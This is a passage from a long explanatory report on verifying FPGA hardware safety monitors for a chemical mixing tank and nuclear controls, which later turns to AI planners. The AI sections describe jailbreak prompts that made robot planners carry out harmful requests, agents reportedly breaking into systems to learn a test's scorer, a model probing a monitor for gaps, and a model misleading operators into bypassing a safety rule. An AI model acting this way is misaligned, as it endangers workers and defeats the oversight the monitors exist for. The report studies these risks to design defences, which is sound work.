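Several of the same researchers worked with EPRI on SymPLe, an FPGA controller that gives up computing power to make verification easier. Engineers assemble a program from ready-made function blocks, as on a safety PLC, but the blocks are circuits and there is no operating system. Each program runs in its own "task lane", which executes the blocks in a fixed order and repeats the sequence at a set interval, such as every 50 milliseconds. Blocks can affect each other only through their declared connections.

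*Realizing Verifiable I&C and Embedded Digital Devices for Nuclear Power* (Gibson, Elks et al., 2017) reports formal proofs for every block except the PID block, a standard controller that responds to an error's present size, its running total and its rate of change. *SymPLe* (Gibson and Elks, 2018) reports proofs for all the blocks in version 1.0. The PID block, the most complicated in the library, behaved much like a conventional software version, but its fixed-point arithmetic caused some performance problems.

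The team used the blocks to build a start controller for a nuclear plant's emergency diesel generator. The controller ran on a Xilinx Kintex-7 FPGA and later on an industrial controller connected to simulated equipment. The team used separate software to check that the generated hardware kept the properties proved for the model, and they generated tests for unusual values and execution orders.

One task lane used less than 0.5% of the Kintex-7's lookup tables and flip-flops, and Gibson and colleagues estimated that the chip could hold about ten lanes. But the chip has roughly 400,000 flip-flops, so 0.5% is about 2,000. A lane could therefore contain far more state than the tank's whole monitor, too much to test exhaustively. SymPLe's safety case depends on its proofs and on the rules for combining blocks.

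Even if the blocks have all been proved correct, an engineer can still build a faulty program from them, for example by connecting a latch to the wrong timer. The FAA warns that a device made entirely of simple items may be complex. SymPLe's restrictions make the combined behaviour easier to work out, but someone still has to specify what each application should do and verify that it does so.

At the end of 2018, a trial run of the approval process for commercial equipment in nuclear plants was still under way. A demonstration prototype was due the following year, and version 2.0, which duplicates circuits to tolerate faults, was unfinished. Hite, Deloglos and colleagues presented the approach in a nuclear engineering journal in 2021 (*SymPLe*). Gibson and colleagues rule out functions that require powerful processors or databases, but a simple monitor doesn't need them.

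### Does proof only move the trust elsewhere?

A common objection to formal proof is that it shifts an outsider's trust from the circuit to the specification and the software that checked the proof. The concern about specifications is justified. A circuit proved to enforce Rules A, B and C would still let the controller fill a cold tank with unreacted reagent, because none of those rules prohibits it. The FAA requires developers to check that a chip's requirements are correct and complete, and the check must be independent for the two most critical levels.

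But exhaustive testing also depends on the specification. Testing a device with 20 state bits produces about a billion sets of outputs, too many for a person to check, so a second program has to calculate the right answers. If its author misunderstood the rule, the program can produce the same wrong answers as the device, and the test won't catch them.

Proving Rule B doesn't show that the drain ever opens, because a circuit that never opened it would still satisfy the rule. A few ordinary tests guard against this, such as checking that the drain opens once the heater has been off for 301 ticks.

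Errors in the tools are easier to deal with. The FAA allows a developer to rely on a tool's output if an independent check covers the errors the tool could have made. Rule C's invariant suits this approach because it is one sentence long and anyone can check it with a different tool. Some solvers also output each step of a proof, so that a much smaller program can confirm it.

Neither method establishes that every chip will be fast enough for its clock. A proof about logic holds only if each flip-flop receives its new value before the next tick, and a test at room temperature covers only one chip under one set of conditions. The FAA therefore calls for timing checks that allow for changes in temperature and supply voltage, and for variation between chips. The tank monitor's slow clock makes its timing easy to meet, because an FPGA can add seven ten-bit totals in well under a microsecond and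 has a millisecond to do it.

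## How can an outsider know that the installed chip is the verified design?

A proof about the mixing tank's monitor applies to a design file, but the device in the cabinet is a chip on a circuit board. Two programs do most of the conversion from file to chip. A synthesiser turns the hardware description into a *netlist*, which lists the gates and flip-flops and their connections. A place-and-route tool then assigns each of these to a physical location on the chip and writes the configuration file. An error or a deliberate change can enter at any step between the design file and the installed chip.

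| Link | What can go wrong | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | It omits a hazard, as Rules A to C omit the cold tank | Compare it with a list of the plant's hazards |
| Hardware description | A coding error or a hidden trigger | Read every line and repeat the proof |
| Netlist | The synthesiser changes the behaviour or removes a circuit | Run an equivalence check and count the flip-flops |
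| Configuration file | Wrong connections, or signals too slow for the clock | Repeat the timing analysis and rebuild the file |
| Chip | It holds a different file, or it is faulty or counterfeit | Read back the configuration and test the chip |
| Board | The settings are wrong, or a programming port still works | Compare the board with its drawings and try the port |
| Wiring | A wire bypasses the monitor's contact | Trace the wires and send a forbidden command |

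### From the design to the netlist

*Equivalence checking* shows that two versions of a circuit behave identically. The checking program pairs each flip-flop in the hardware description with one in the netlist. It then shows that both flip-flops in each pair receive the same next value, whatever the inputs and stored bits. If the two circuits also start in the same state and compute the same outputs from the same inputs and stored bits, they will always behave identically.

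For Rule A's flag, s, the synthesiser might replace

NOT stop AND (start OR s)

with

(NOT stop AND start) OR (NOT stop AND s)

The two formulas agree for all eight combinations of start, stop and s. In a larger circuit, a solver searches for a combination in which the versions differ. It only has to compare one tick, so the number of reachable states hardly matters, and chip makers routinely check designs with millions of gates.

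The check is harder if the synthesiser changes how the circuit stores its state. It might replace five flags for the tank's batch phases with a three-bit number, and the flip-flops in the synthesised circuit would no longer match those in the verified design one to one. For a small monitor, the designer can forbid such changes and accept a few extra gates.

Synthesisers sometimes introduce errors. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools* (2020), Herklotz and Wickerson ran randomly generated designs through four synthesisers and compared the netlists with the original designs. Three of the four sometimes produced a netlist that behaved differently from the original. Van Blommestein's *FPGA Equivalence Checking for a Nuclear Safety Controller* reports that nuclear engineers also use equivalence checking, but it is a short notice from a company that sells the software, and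 it gives no design sizes or results.

An equivalence check can miss the removal of a spare circuit. *The current state of FPGA technology in the nuclear domain* (Ranta, 2012), a survey from the Finnish research centre VTT, warns that design tools may delete the extra copies in a voting circuit as redundant. The smaller circuit behaves identically as long as nothing fails, so it can pass the check. An inspector therefore also has to count the flip-flops in the netlist.

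A *verified compiler* removes the need to check each netlist, because its developers have proved that its output always matches its input. Lööw's Lutsig (2021) compiles a subset of Verilog, a common hardware description language, to netlists for FPGAs. The proof doesn't cover place-and-route, so the outsider still has to check that step.

### Rebuilding and reading back the configuration

If a second party can independently produce an identical configuration file, it knows that nobody altered the original. Ranta points out that finding the best placement and routing for a design is too hard, so the tools use approximations and may produce a different layout each time. To reproduce the file, the second party needs the same tool version, settings and random seed.

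Most place-and-route tools are also the chip maker's own closed software. Project IceStorm is an exception. It has documented the configuration format of Lattice's small iCE40 FPGAs since 2015. The largest iCE40 it covers has 7,680 logic cells, each with one flip-flop, and a configuration file of roughly a million bits. The tank's monitor has fewer than 200 state bits even with Rule D, so it would fit easily.

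Two parties who use the same faulty tool will get the same faulty file. But IceStorm can also translate a configuration file back into a circuit description, which an equivalence checker can compare with the original design. The outsider then has to trust the checker and IceStorm's description of the file format, but not the synthesiser or the place-and-route tool.

The last step is to compare the approved file with what the chip holds. Many SRAM FPGAs can send out their whole configuration. The comparison has to skip bits the design uses as working memory, since those change in normal operation. Some flash chips only report whether a file the tester supplies matches. Makers often let customers disable read-back to protect their designs from copying, so an outsider should ask about read-back before the engineer locks the chip.

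Read-back also relies on the chip's own circuits, and a counterfeit could return the right file while doing something else. Buying blank chips at random from ordinary stock makes this attack harder, because the manufacturer can't know which chip will guard the tank.

### Relays, FPGAs and custom chips

The three main types of FPGA differ in how they hold their configuration. An SRAM chip keeps it in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so the chip reloads the configuration from a separate memory at every start. A flash chip stores it as trapped electric charge, as a USB stick does. An antifuse chip holds it in permanent connections, made when a programming current turns thin layers of insulation into conductors.

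| Carrier | What an outsider can inspect | How someone could change the rule | What radiation or wear does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays | Every contact and wire | Move a wire or add a jumper | Contacts wear out or weld shut |
| Discrete logic chips | Every connection between chips | Cut or add a connection | Radiation can flip state bits |
| Antifuse FPGA | Design files and behaviour | Replace the chip | State bits can flip, but connections are permanent |
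| Flash FPGA | Design files, behaviour and sometimes a file comparison | Reprogram the chip unless it is locked | State bits can flip; the configuration is more robust than in SRAM |
| SRAM FPGA | Design files, behaviour and often the full configuration | Replace the file that loads at start-up | State bits and configuration bits can flip |
| Custom chip | Design files, behaviour and microscope images | Alter the design before manufacture or replace the chip | State bits can flip, but connections are permanent |

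Relays are the easiest to inspect and would suit Rules A and B, which need one latching relay and one time-delay relay. They are impractical for Rule C. With discrete logic, Rules A to C would need a dozen chips of eight flip-flops each to store their 90 bits, plus adders and gates, and a patient inspector could still trace every connection.

Ranta reports that many sources consider antifuse FPGAs the best choice for safety-critical systems, because nobody can reprogram them and they resist radiation best. Flash FPGAs come close if the engineer locks the chip and destroys the password. But with antifuse, an adjustable limit has to go in a separate memory, which needs its own protection. A custom chip is usually economical only in quantities of millions, and its manufacturer sees the design in advance.

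All these chips age. Ranta describes how charge gradually collects in a transistor's insulation and slows its switching, until signals may arrive too late for the clock. A timing check on a new chip therefore needs a margin for wear. Older manufacturing processes with larger transistors are generally more robust, and a monitor this small doesn't need a modern process.

### When a stored bit flips

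A particle of radiation can flip a bit in the monitor's stored state without damaging the chip. If one of Rule C's ten-minute totals is 600 mL and its highest binary digit flips, the total falls to 88 mL and the monitor allows another 512 mL. The wrong total disappears when its block expires, at most 70 minutes after the block began.

A flipped configuration bit changes the rule. In an FPGA, Rule A's logic fits in a lookup table with one entry for each combination of start, stop and s. When all three are 0, the entry should be 0. If it flips to 1, the flag turns on at the next tick without a start command, and the heater can run in an unstirred tank. Stopping the stirrer clears the flag for only one tick. Resetting the flip-flops doesn't fix the fault, because the table is still wrong.

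*Scrubbing* repeatedly checks the configuration against a reference copy or an error-correcting code and rewrites any wrong bits, but it doesn't repair the monitor's state. Suppose a scrubber corrects Rule A's table one second after the flip. The flag has already switched on, and the correct rule keeps it on until the next stop command. After any repair, the monitor should restart from its worst-case state, as it does after a power cut.

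State bits need their own protection. Adding four check bits to six state bits lets a circuit find and correct any single flipped bit among the ten, and a fifth check bit lets it also detect two flips. The circuit has to correct errors often enough that they don't accumulate.

The alternative is triplication, with three copies of each flip-flop and a majority vote. The vote should feed back into all three copies to correct any wrong one. Otherwise the wrong copy can stay wrong until a second copy flips, and the two then outvote the good one. Ranta cites research showing that voting within many small modules is more reliable than one vote at the end. Triplication increases the 90 bits to 270, but a healthy device still has the same number of distinct states.

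### What a regulator asked for

The NRC's *Wolf Creek Generating Station* (2009) reviews the safety of the first FPGA system that the US regulator considered for a safety function. The system opens and closes the valves that isolate a reactor's steam and feedwater pipes. Simplified, each valve's logic has three conditions, "keep open", "closing" and "keep closed", and "closing" lasts 60 seconds. If the timer counts the system's 10-millisecond cycles, the logic has 6,002 states, which fit in 13 bits, only three bits more than Rules A and B.

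Even so, approval took two years. The owner applied in March 2007 and sent 25 more letters. The application also covered new valves.

The manufacturer, CS Innovations, had to review the hardware description line by line. People outside the design team built two separate test benches, each with a different simulator, and neither used the designer's. NRC staff visited twice. They chose some of the plant's requirements, traced them to the code and the tests, and compared circuit diagrams with the intended functions.

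The NRC found the manufacturer's checking thorough but not independent enough, because the checkers had helped design the underlying platform. It credited a second check by an outside contractor that the plant's owner had hired. Ranta supports such caution with a case in which outside experts found serious errors that a separate team within the same organisation had missed.

Each FPGA that handles safety signals contains two versions of the logic, and a board that detects a disagreement between them switches its outputs to a safe setting and stops. The synthesiser produced both versions from the same description, using different settings. Comparing them can therefore expose a synthesis error or a flipped bit that affects only one version, but an error in the description would appear in both. The NRC accepted this partly because the system was simple enough for people to compare the two circuit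 diagrams. It warned that a more complex system might need two independently written descriptions. An outsider can't compare the diagrams using the public report, because the details are proprietary.

For the finished device, the manufacturer used controlled copies of the configuration and tested the programmed boards, and the owner planned further tests after delivery and installation. The boards also use a cyclic redundancy check, a short number calculated from the stored settings, to detect accidental changes. However, an intruder who can rewrite the settings can usually recalculate the number.

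Later approvals cover families of boards. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation for Topical Report 6002-00301* approves the general platform that grew out of Wolf Creek, but it does not cover the construction and testing of any particular system. A buyer who relies on it still has to check the installed device.

A certificate under one standard also does not replace a regulator's own review. Nuclear Engineering International reports that RadICS, a Ukrainian FPGA platform, obtained an IEC 61508 certificate in 2014. Its maker applied to the NRC in 2016 and received approval in 2019. Another approved platform, HIPS, uses two different FPGA technologies to reduce the risk of a shared failure, according to its supplier Paragon.

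### Changes after installation

A device that passed every check can still change later. Control Global's *Patent issued for securing Intelligent Electronic Device (IED) networks* (2020), by Joe Weiss, claims that researchers with no power-industry experience took less than a day to compromise an SEL-751A, one of the commercial relays that Quanta tested for protection against Aurora. Weiss writes that a demonstration at a 2016 conference turned the relay into a device that could start an Aurora event. He took part in the demonstration and helped develop a patented remedy, so he has an interest in the claim, and he offers no independent confirmation.

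At Wolf Creek, only the manufacturer can change the logic. The owner agreed not to keep the reprogramming tools on site, and its staff replace whole boards instead of reprogramming them. The test port can't change how the system behaves, and connecting a computer to it sets off an alarm in the control room. Every design change needs a formal notice, and an independent engineer at the plant evaluates the change before installation.

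How much checking an update needs depends on how well the parts are separated. When RadICS added new modules, the NRC's review of the *RadICS Topical Report* covered only the changes and left earlier approvals in force. But inside a single FPGA, changing one number can make the place-and-route tool move every circuit.

| Change to the tank's monitor | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new limit in a settings memory | The value, everything that depends on it, and who can write to the memory |
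| A new limit in the logic | The proof, netlist, timing, configuration file and loaded chip |
| The same design, rebuilt with a newer tool | The netlist, timing, configuration file and loaded chip |
| A replacement board with the same file | The loaded chip, board settings and wiring |

Even a new limit can require another change to the design. Suppose the owner raises Rule C's limit from 600 to 700 mL. After a power cut, the monitor still assumes that 600 mL has just gone in, so it allows another 100 mL. If 700 mL had already gone in, the total then exceeds the new limit. The assumed amount has to rise with the limit, but only someone who repeats the proof is likely to notice this.

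If the monitor accepts updates electronically, a cryptographic signature can show that the right people approved a file. It doesn't show that the file is the latest version, so an intruder could reload an old one with a known fault. To prevent this, the monitor needs a stored version number that can only increase, in addition to the circuit that checks signatures, and an outsider would have to verify both. If staff instead update the monitor by replacing a whole sealed board, it needs neither the version number nor the signature circuit.

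## What changes when the commands come from an AI model?

The mixing tank's monitor applies the same rules whether commands come from a PLC program, a person at a keyboard or a large language model. A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to produce text, including plans and commands. Its wording, however persuasive, cannot close an open contact. But engineers usually choose a monitor's margins and tests for a controller that does much the same thing every day, and a language model may not behave that consistently.

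### How language models reach machinery

Language models come closest to machinery when they are used in robots. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of using them. Some models turn an instruction directly into motor movements, though their performance is still far below what consumer products need. In other projects, a language model writes a scoring rule, and a second program learns to maximise the score. A language model can also act as a planner, choosing from a short list of functions, such as going to a named place, that ordinary software carries out.

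An AI planner could control the tank with the same eight on-and-off commands that a PLC uses, so the monitor would need no new inputs. If the planner could also choose the pump's speed, the designer would have to check the rules at every speed the pump can reach.

Industrial plants have generally kept language models further from the equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US and six other countries, sorts AI uses by level, from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, some PLCs already ran small predictive models, for example to detect unusual readings, while language models typically worked at the business levels, sometimes on data exported from the plant. In a notice the following May, CISA (2026) described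 AI agents, which take actions on their own, as increasingly common in mission-critical environments, and listed unexpected behaviour and unclear accountability among the risks.

### What the official guidance asks for

The 2025 guidance, which is voluntary, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. CISA also recommends, but does not require, limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and setting thresholds at which the plant falls back to conventional automation or manual control.

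A hardware monitor fits this advice reasonably well, since the model chooses the doses and fixed logic makes the safety decision. A person is still needed, but may be too slow to do the monitor's job. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice. At full speed, the tank's pump delivers Rule D's entire 300 mL allowance in two minutes.

European law will soon make a similar distinction. The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as well as machines that have such systems built in to ensure safety. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*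 interprets the term broadly enough that a model may count even if its parameters stay fixed after training. Intertek sells testing services, so it has an interest in a broad reading.

Under this wording, the requirement doesn't seem to apply to a language model that only chooses doses, as long as fixed logic performs the safety function. Manufacturers would then have a commercial reason to keep the model separate from that logic.

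The details may still change. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP reports that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, and that manufacturers may meanwhile rely on standards adopted under the AI Act. The *Joint Industry Position*, an industry statement, asked the Commission to postpone the outside assessments by at least 24 months.

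### A less predictable controller

A PLC program for the tank might produce a dozen different series of commands, and an engineer can find them all by reading the program. A language model choosing from eight commands could send any of more than a billion series of ten. CISA notes that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same request can produce different commands on different days. Testing a monitor on a year of recorded production therefore covers only a small sample of what a model might send. The proof for Rule C covers every series of doses, so it holds whether a PLC program or a model sends the commands.

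The model may also send dangerous commands more often, which makes the monitor's failures matter more. Suppose the monitor allows 1% of dangerous commands. If the controller sends one such command a decade, the monitor lets one through every thousand years on average. If the controller sends one a week, the monitor lets one through about every two years. IEC 61508 similarly distinguishes safety functions by how often a plant needs them. It limits the chance of failing when needed for functions needed at most once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for those needed more often.

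Even without dangerous commands, a model can use up safety margins that the old program did not. In normal running, the tank holds at most 100 mL of unreacted reagent, a third of Rule D's limit. A model told to finish batches faster may bring the tank to 299 mL every hour. If scale in the pipes has reduced the cooling by a fifth, the true limit is 240 mL. The old program would have stayed well below that, but the model would exceed it every hour, and the monitor would allow every dose. The designer has to choose Rule D's figures as if the tank will often be at the limit.

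#### Long tasks and shared machines

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a task that lasts for days it may lose the record of its early doses. The monitor's totals don't depend on the model's memory. But a long task also gives harm more time to build up over periods longer than the monitor's window, so a batch total, which runs until the tank drains, is more useful with a model than with a fixed recipe.

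Several agents may share one tank. If two agents each send ten commands, those commands can arrive in 184,756 different orders. One agent may start the stirrer and request heat a minute later, without knowing that the other agent has since stopped the stirrer. Rule A blocks the heater in that case whichever agent sends the command, and Rule C's single total for the tank includes both agents' doses.

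The designer may still want only one agent to control the tank at a time. With ten agents, the monitor needs four bits to record which one is in control, or that none is. It also needs a reliable way to identify the sender, such as a separate wire from each agent's computer. Otherwise, one agent could send commands under another's name. CISA recommends that logs identify an AI system separately from people and other machines, which would help an investigator find out who sent each command.

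#### Finding whatever passes

A broken controller has no goal, so it will seldom hit a gap in the monitor's coverage that opens for a few minutes an hour, such as those at window edges and resets. An AI model that keeps trying alternatives until one works is more likely to find such a gap, even if nobody asked it to defeat the monitor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a security test, and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

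If a designer has proved the monitor's logic correct for every series of commands, repeated attempts won't expose a gap in it. They could still expose an error in the physical assumptions, such as a flow that the meter doesn't register. The designer can limit the number of attempts with a counter that goes up by one at each refusal and down by one every six minutes. When the count reaches ten, the monitor hands the tank to a conventional controller until someone investigates. The counter needs four bits and its timer needs nine.

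### Checking a model's actions against temporal rules

Researchers have already tested temporal rules on language models, using software. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 household tasks in a simulator, such as putting salmon in the fridge, along with up to five rules. Their "safety chip" is a program. A language model translates the rules from English into temporal logic, an expert checks the translation, and the program turns the result into a finite-state machine. Before each action, the program checks whether it would break a rule. If so, the program blocks the action, sends GPT-4 the reason and prompts it for another action.

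In one set of tests, the rules covered only the order in which the model entered four rooms. A second set added rules about objects, and a third used a Spot robot dog with up to ten rules at once. The table shows how often runs broke no rules.

| How the system applied the rules | Room order | Household objects | Spot robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 38% | 30% | Not tested |
| In the model's instructions | 56% | 56% | 34% |
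| Safety chip, translation unchecked | 84% | 94% | Not tested |
| Safety chip, translation checked by an expert | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the checked rules, the model also completed 98% of its tasks in all three settings. With unchecked translations, completion fell to 76% for room order and 88% for household objects, because a wrong rule can block a harmless action. When its instructions contained more than five rules, the model controlling the Spot robot broke at least one of them in every run.

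These tests used a 2023 model, and newer models may follow written instructions much better. The result in the last row should depend less on the model, because the program blocks a forbidden action whichever model proposes it. But this relies on the program having correct information about the robot's surroundings. Yang and colleagues took that information from the simulator or a prepared map, and assumed the robot had no mechanical failures.

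#### How much memory the robot's rules need

One of the Spot rules allows at most three visits to the hallway. A monitor has to store the number of visits so far and whether the robot is in the hallway now, which gives seven cases and takes three bits. "Turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book" takes one bit, and "never pick up the phone" takes none. Counted this way, all ten rules in the published example need at most ten bits, as many as Rules A and B of the tank. With 13 yes-or-no inputs, a test bench running ten million tests a second could try every combination of inputs in every state in under a second.

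A hardware monitor's inputs are much harder to supply than its logic. A flow meter can measure reagent, but no simple sensor detects whether a book is on a shelf. If the monitor took this information from the robot's own cameras and software, it would depend on the system it was meant to check.

Five of the ten rules also require something to happen later, such as visiting the television after the hallway. The safety chip enforces these by blocking the model from declaring the task finished until they are met. A monitor that can only open a contact can't make the robot walk to the television, and the check never runs if the model doesn't declare the task finished.

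### Rules that a second model writes

The designer of the safety chip has to state every rule in advance. Ravichandran and colleagues' RoboGuard starts from three general rules: respect people's privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model, which never receives the user's instructions, uses a map of the robot's surroundings to turn these general rules into specific temporal ones. A conventional program then checks the first model's plan against the specific rules and replaces the plan if it breaks any.

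In one test, the researchers told a robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a rule that stopped the robot from approaching.

Ravichandran and colleagues tried 70 harmful requests in each of three simulated settings, using GPT-4o for both models. When they made the requests plainly, the unguarded planner complied 1.3% of the time. With prompts designed to overcome the model's training, it complied 92.3% of the time, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. The rate rose to 5.2% when they used full access to RoboGuard's internal state to tailor the prompts to it. RoboGuard blocked none of the ten safe tasks.

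On a real wheeled robot, the unguarded planner carried out all 35 harmful requests and the guarded one carried out none. With so few trials, the guarded planner's true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. The researchers also report that the simulated scenes were harder.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the conventional program always enforces the temporal rules it receives, so they attribute the remaining failures to missing or wrong rules. To write the right rules, the second model had to work out, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the failure rate in one setting rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. They also concede that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and that its temporal logic may not suit hazards that depend on the details of a machine's motion.

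RoboGuard checks the order of events within a plan, but the published algorithm resets its state for each new plan. Two plans that each added 400 mL to the tank would both pass a 600 mL limit, unless the map also recorded the reagent already added. Rule C's totals carry over from one plan to the next because the monitor counts everything that enters the tank, regardless of which plan added it.

Each RoboGuard check also requires a language model query of about 4,300 tokens (pieces of words). That is practical for a robot that makes a new plan every few seconds or minutes, but Rule A's circuit produces its result within one tick.

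### A proposal to coordinate agents on an FPGA

None of these experiments used a stateful hardware monitor, and it's unclear whether anyone has tried one with a language model. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (July 2026) propose a similar setup in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*. Their design divides control of a group of machines, such as a drone swarm, into three layers. Language models and other software make plans in the top layer. An FPGA in the middle layer controls when the plans may take effect, and simple circuits near the motors enforce physical limits such as maximum thrust.

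Software reduces each message to a compact token, which can contain the message's topic, sender, confidence level, time stamp, expiry time and priority. The FPGA applies rules to these fields without interpreting the plans themselves. It might release a joint action only if enough agents have agreed within a set time, discard tokens that arrive too late, or wait for a person's approval. The rules come from Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from one place to another when set conditions are met.

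The rules about timing and approval could work well in hardware, because a counter can measure a delay and a key switch can signal approval on its own wire. A rule about confidence is weaker because the sender's software supplies the number. A circuit that requires 90% confidence can check only that the software reported at least 90%. If three agents run the same language model, their agreement adds little assurance, since they may all make the same mistake.

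The memory could also be large. In an invented example, a queue of 64 tokens, each with 72 bits of fields, would take 4,608 bits, compared with fewer than 200 for the tank's monitor. Borghoff and colleagues list other open problems, such as sharing the circuit fairly between agents and changing its rules when agents join or leave. They report no prototype, circuit size or measurements, so the proposal is not yet evidence that the approach works.

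### What a fixed physical rule can and can't cover

A fixed rule works the same way regardless of why the controller sent a command. A model may have misread a temperature, followed a malicious instruction or found an odd way to finish early, and in each case Rule C stops the pump at 600 mL. Nobody has to understand the model's reasoning or redo the proof when the model is replaced. RoboGuard, by contrast, depends on a second model's judgement every time the surroundings change.

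But a fixed rule covers only hazards that someone foresaw and could express in measurable quantities. A limit in litres or degrees cannot express "respect people's privacy". Even measurable hazards can change when a model does something new. Suppose it proposes a recipe with a reagent that releases 4 kJ per millilitre instead of 2. At Rule D's limit of 300 mL, the tank would hold 1,200 kJ, twice what the cooling can remove in ten minutes. The monitor would measure the volume correctly but could not detect that the reagent had changed. A connector that fits only the approved reagent's container would prevent this without any state bits, but only if the designer had thought to include one.

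A model can also cause harm by misleading people. If it wrongly reports that the flow meter is faulty, an operator may believe it and turn on the bypass for Rule C. The bypass panel should therefore show the monitor's own readings.

A plant can use both kinds of check, with software interpreting the situation before commands reach the simpler hardware monitor. RoboGuard cut the share of harmful requests that the robot carried out by a factor of 40. If the tank received one dangerous command a week, a monitor that misses 1% of them would let one through about every two years. Adding a software check that reduced dangerous commands by the same factor would extend that to about 77 years. This estimate assumes that the two checks fail independently, and the tank may not behave like the simulated robots.
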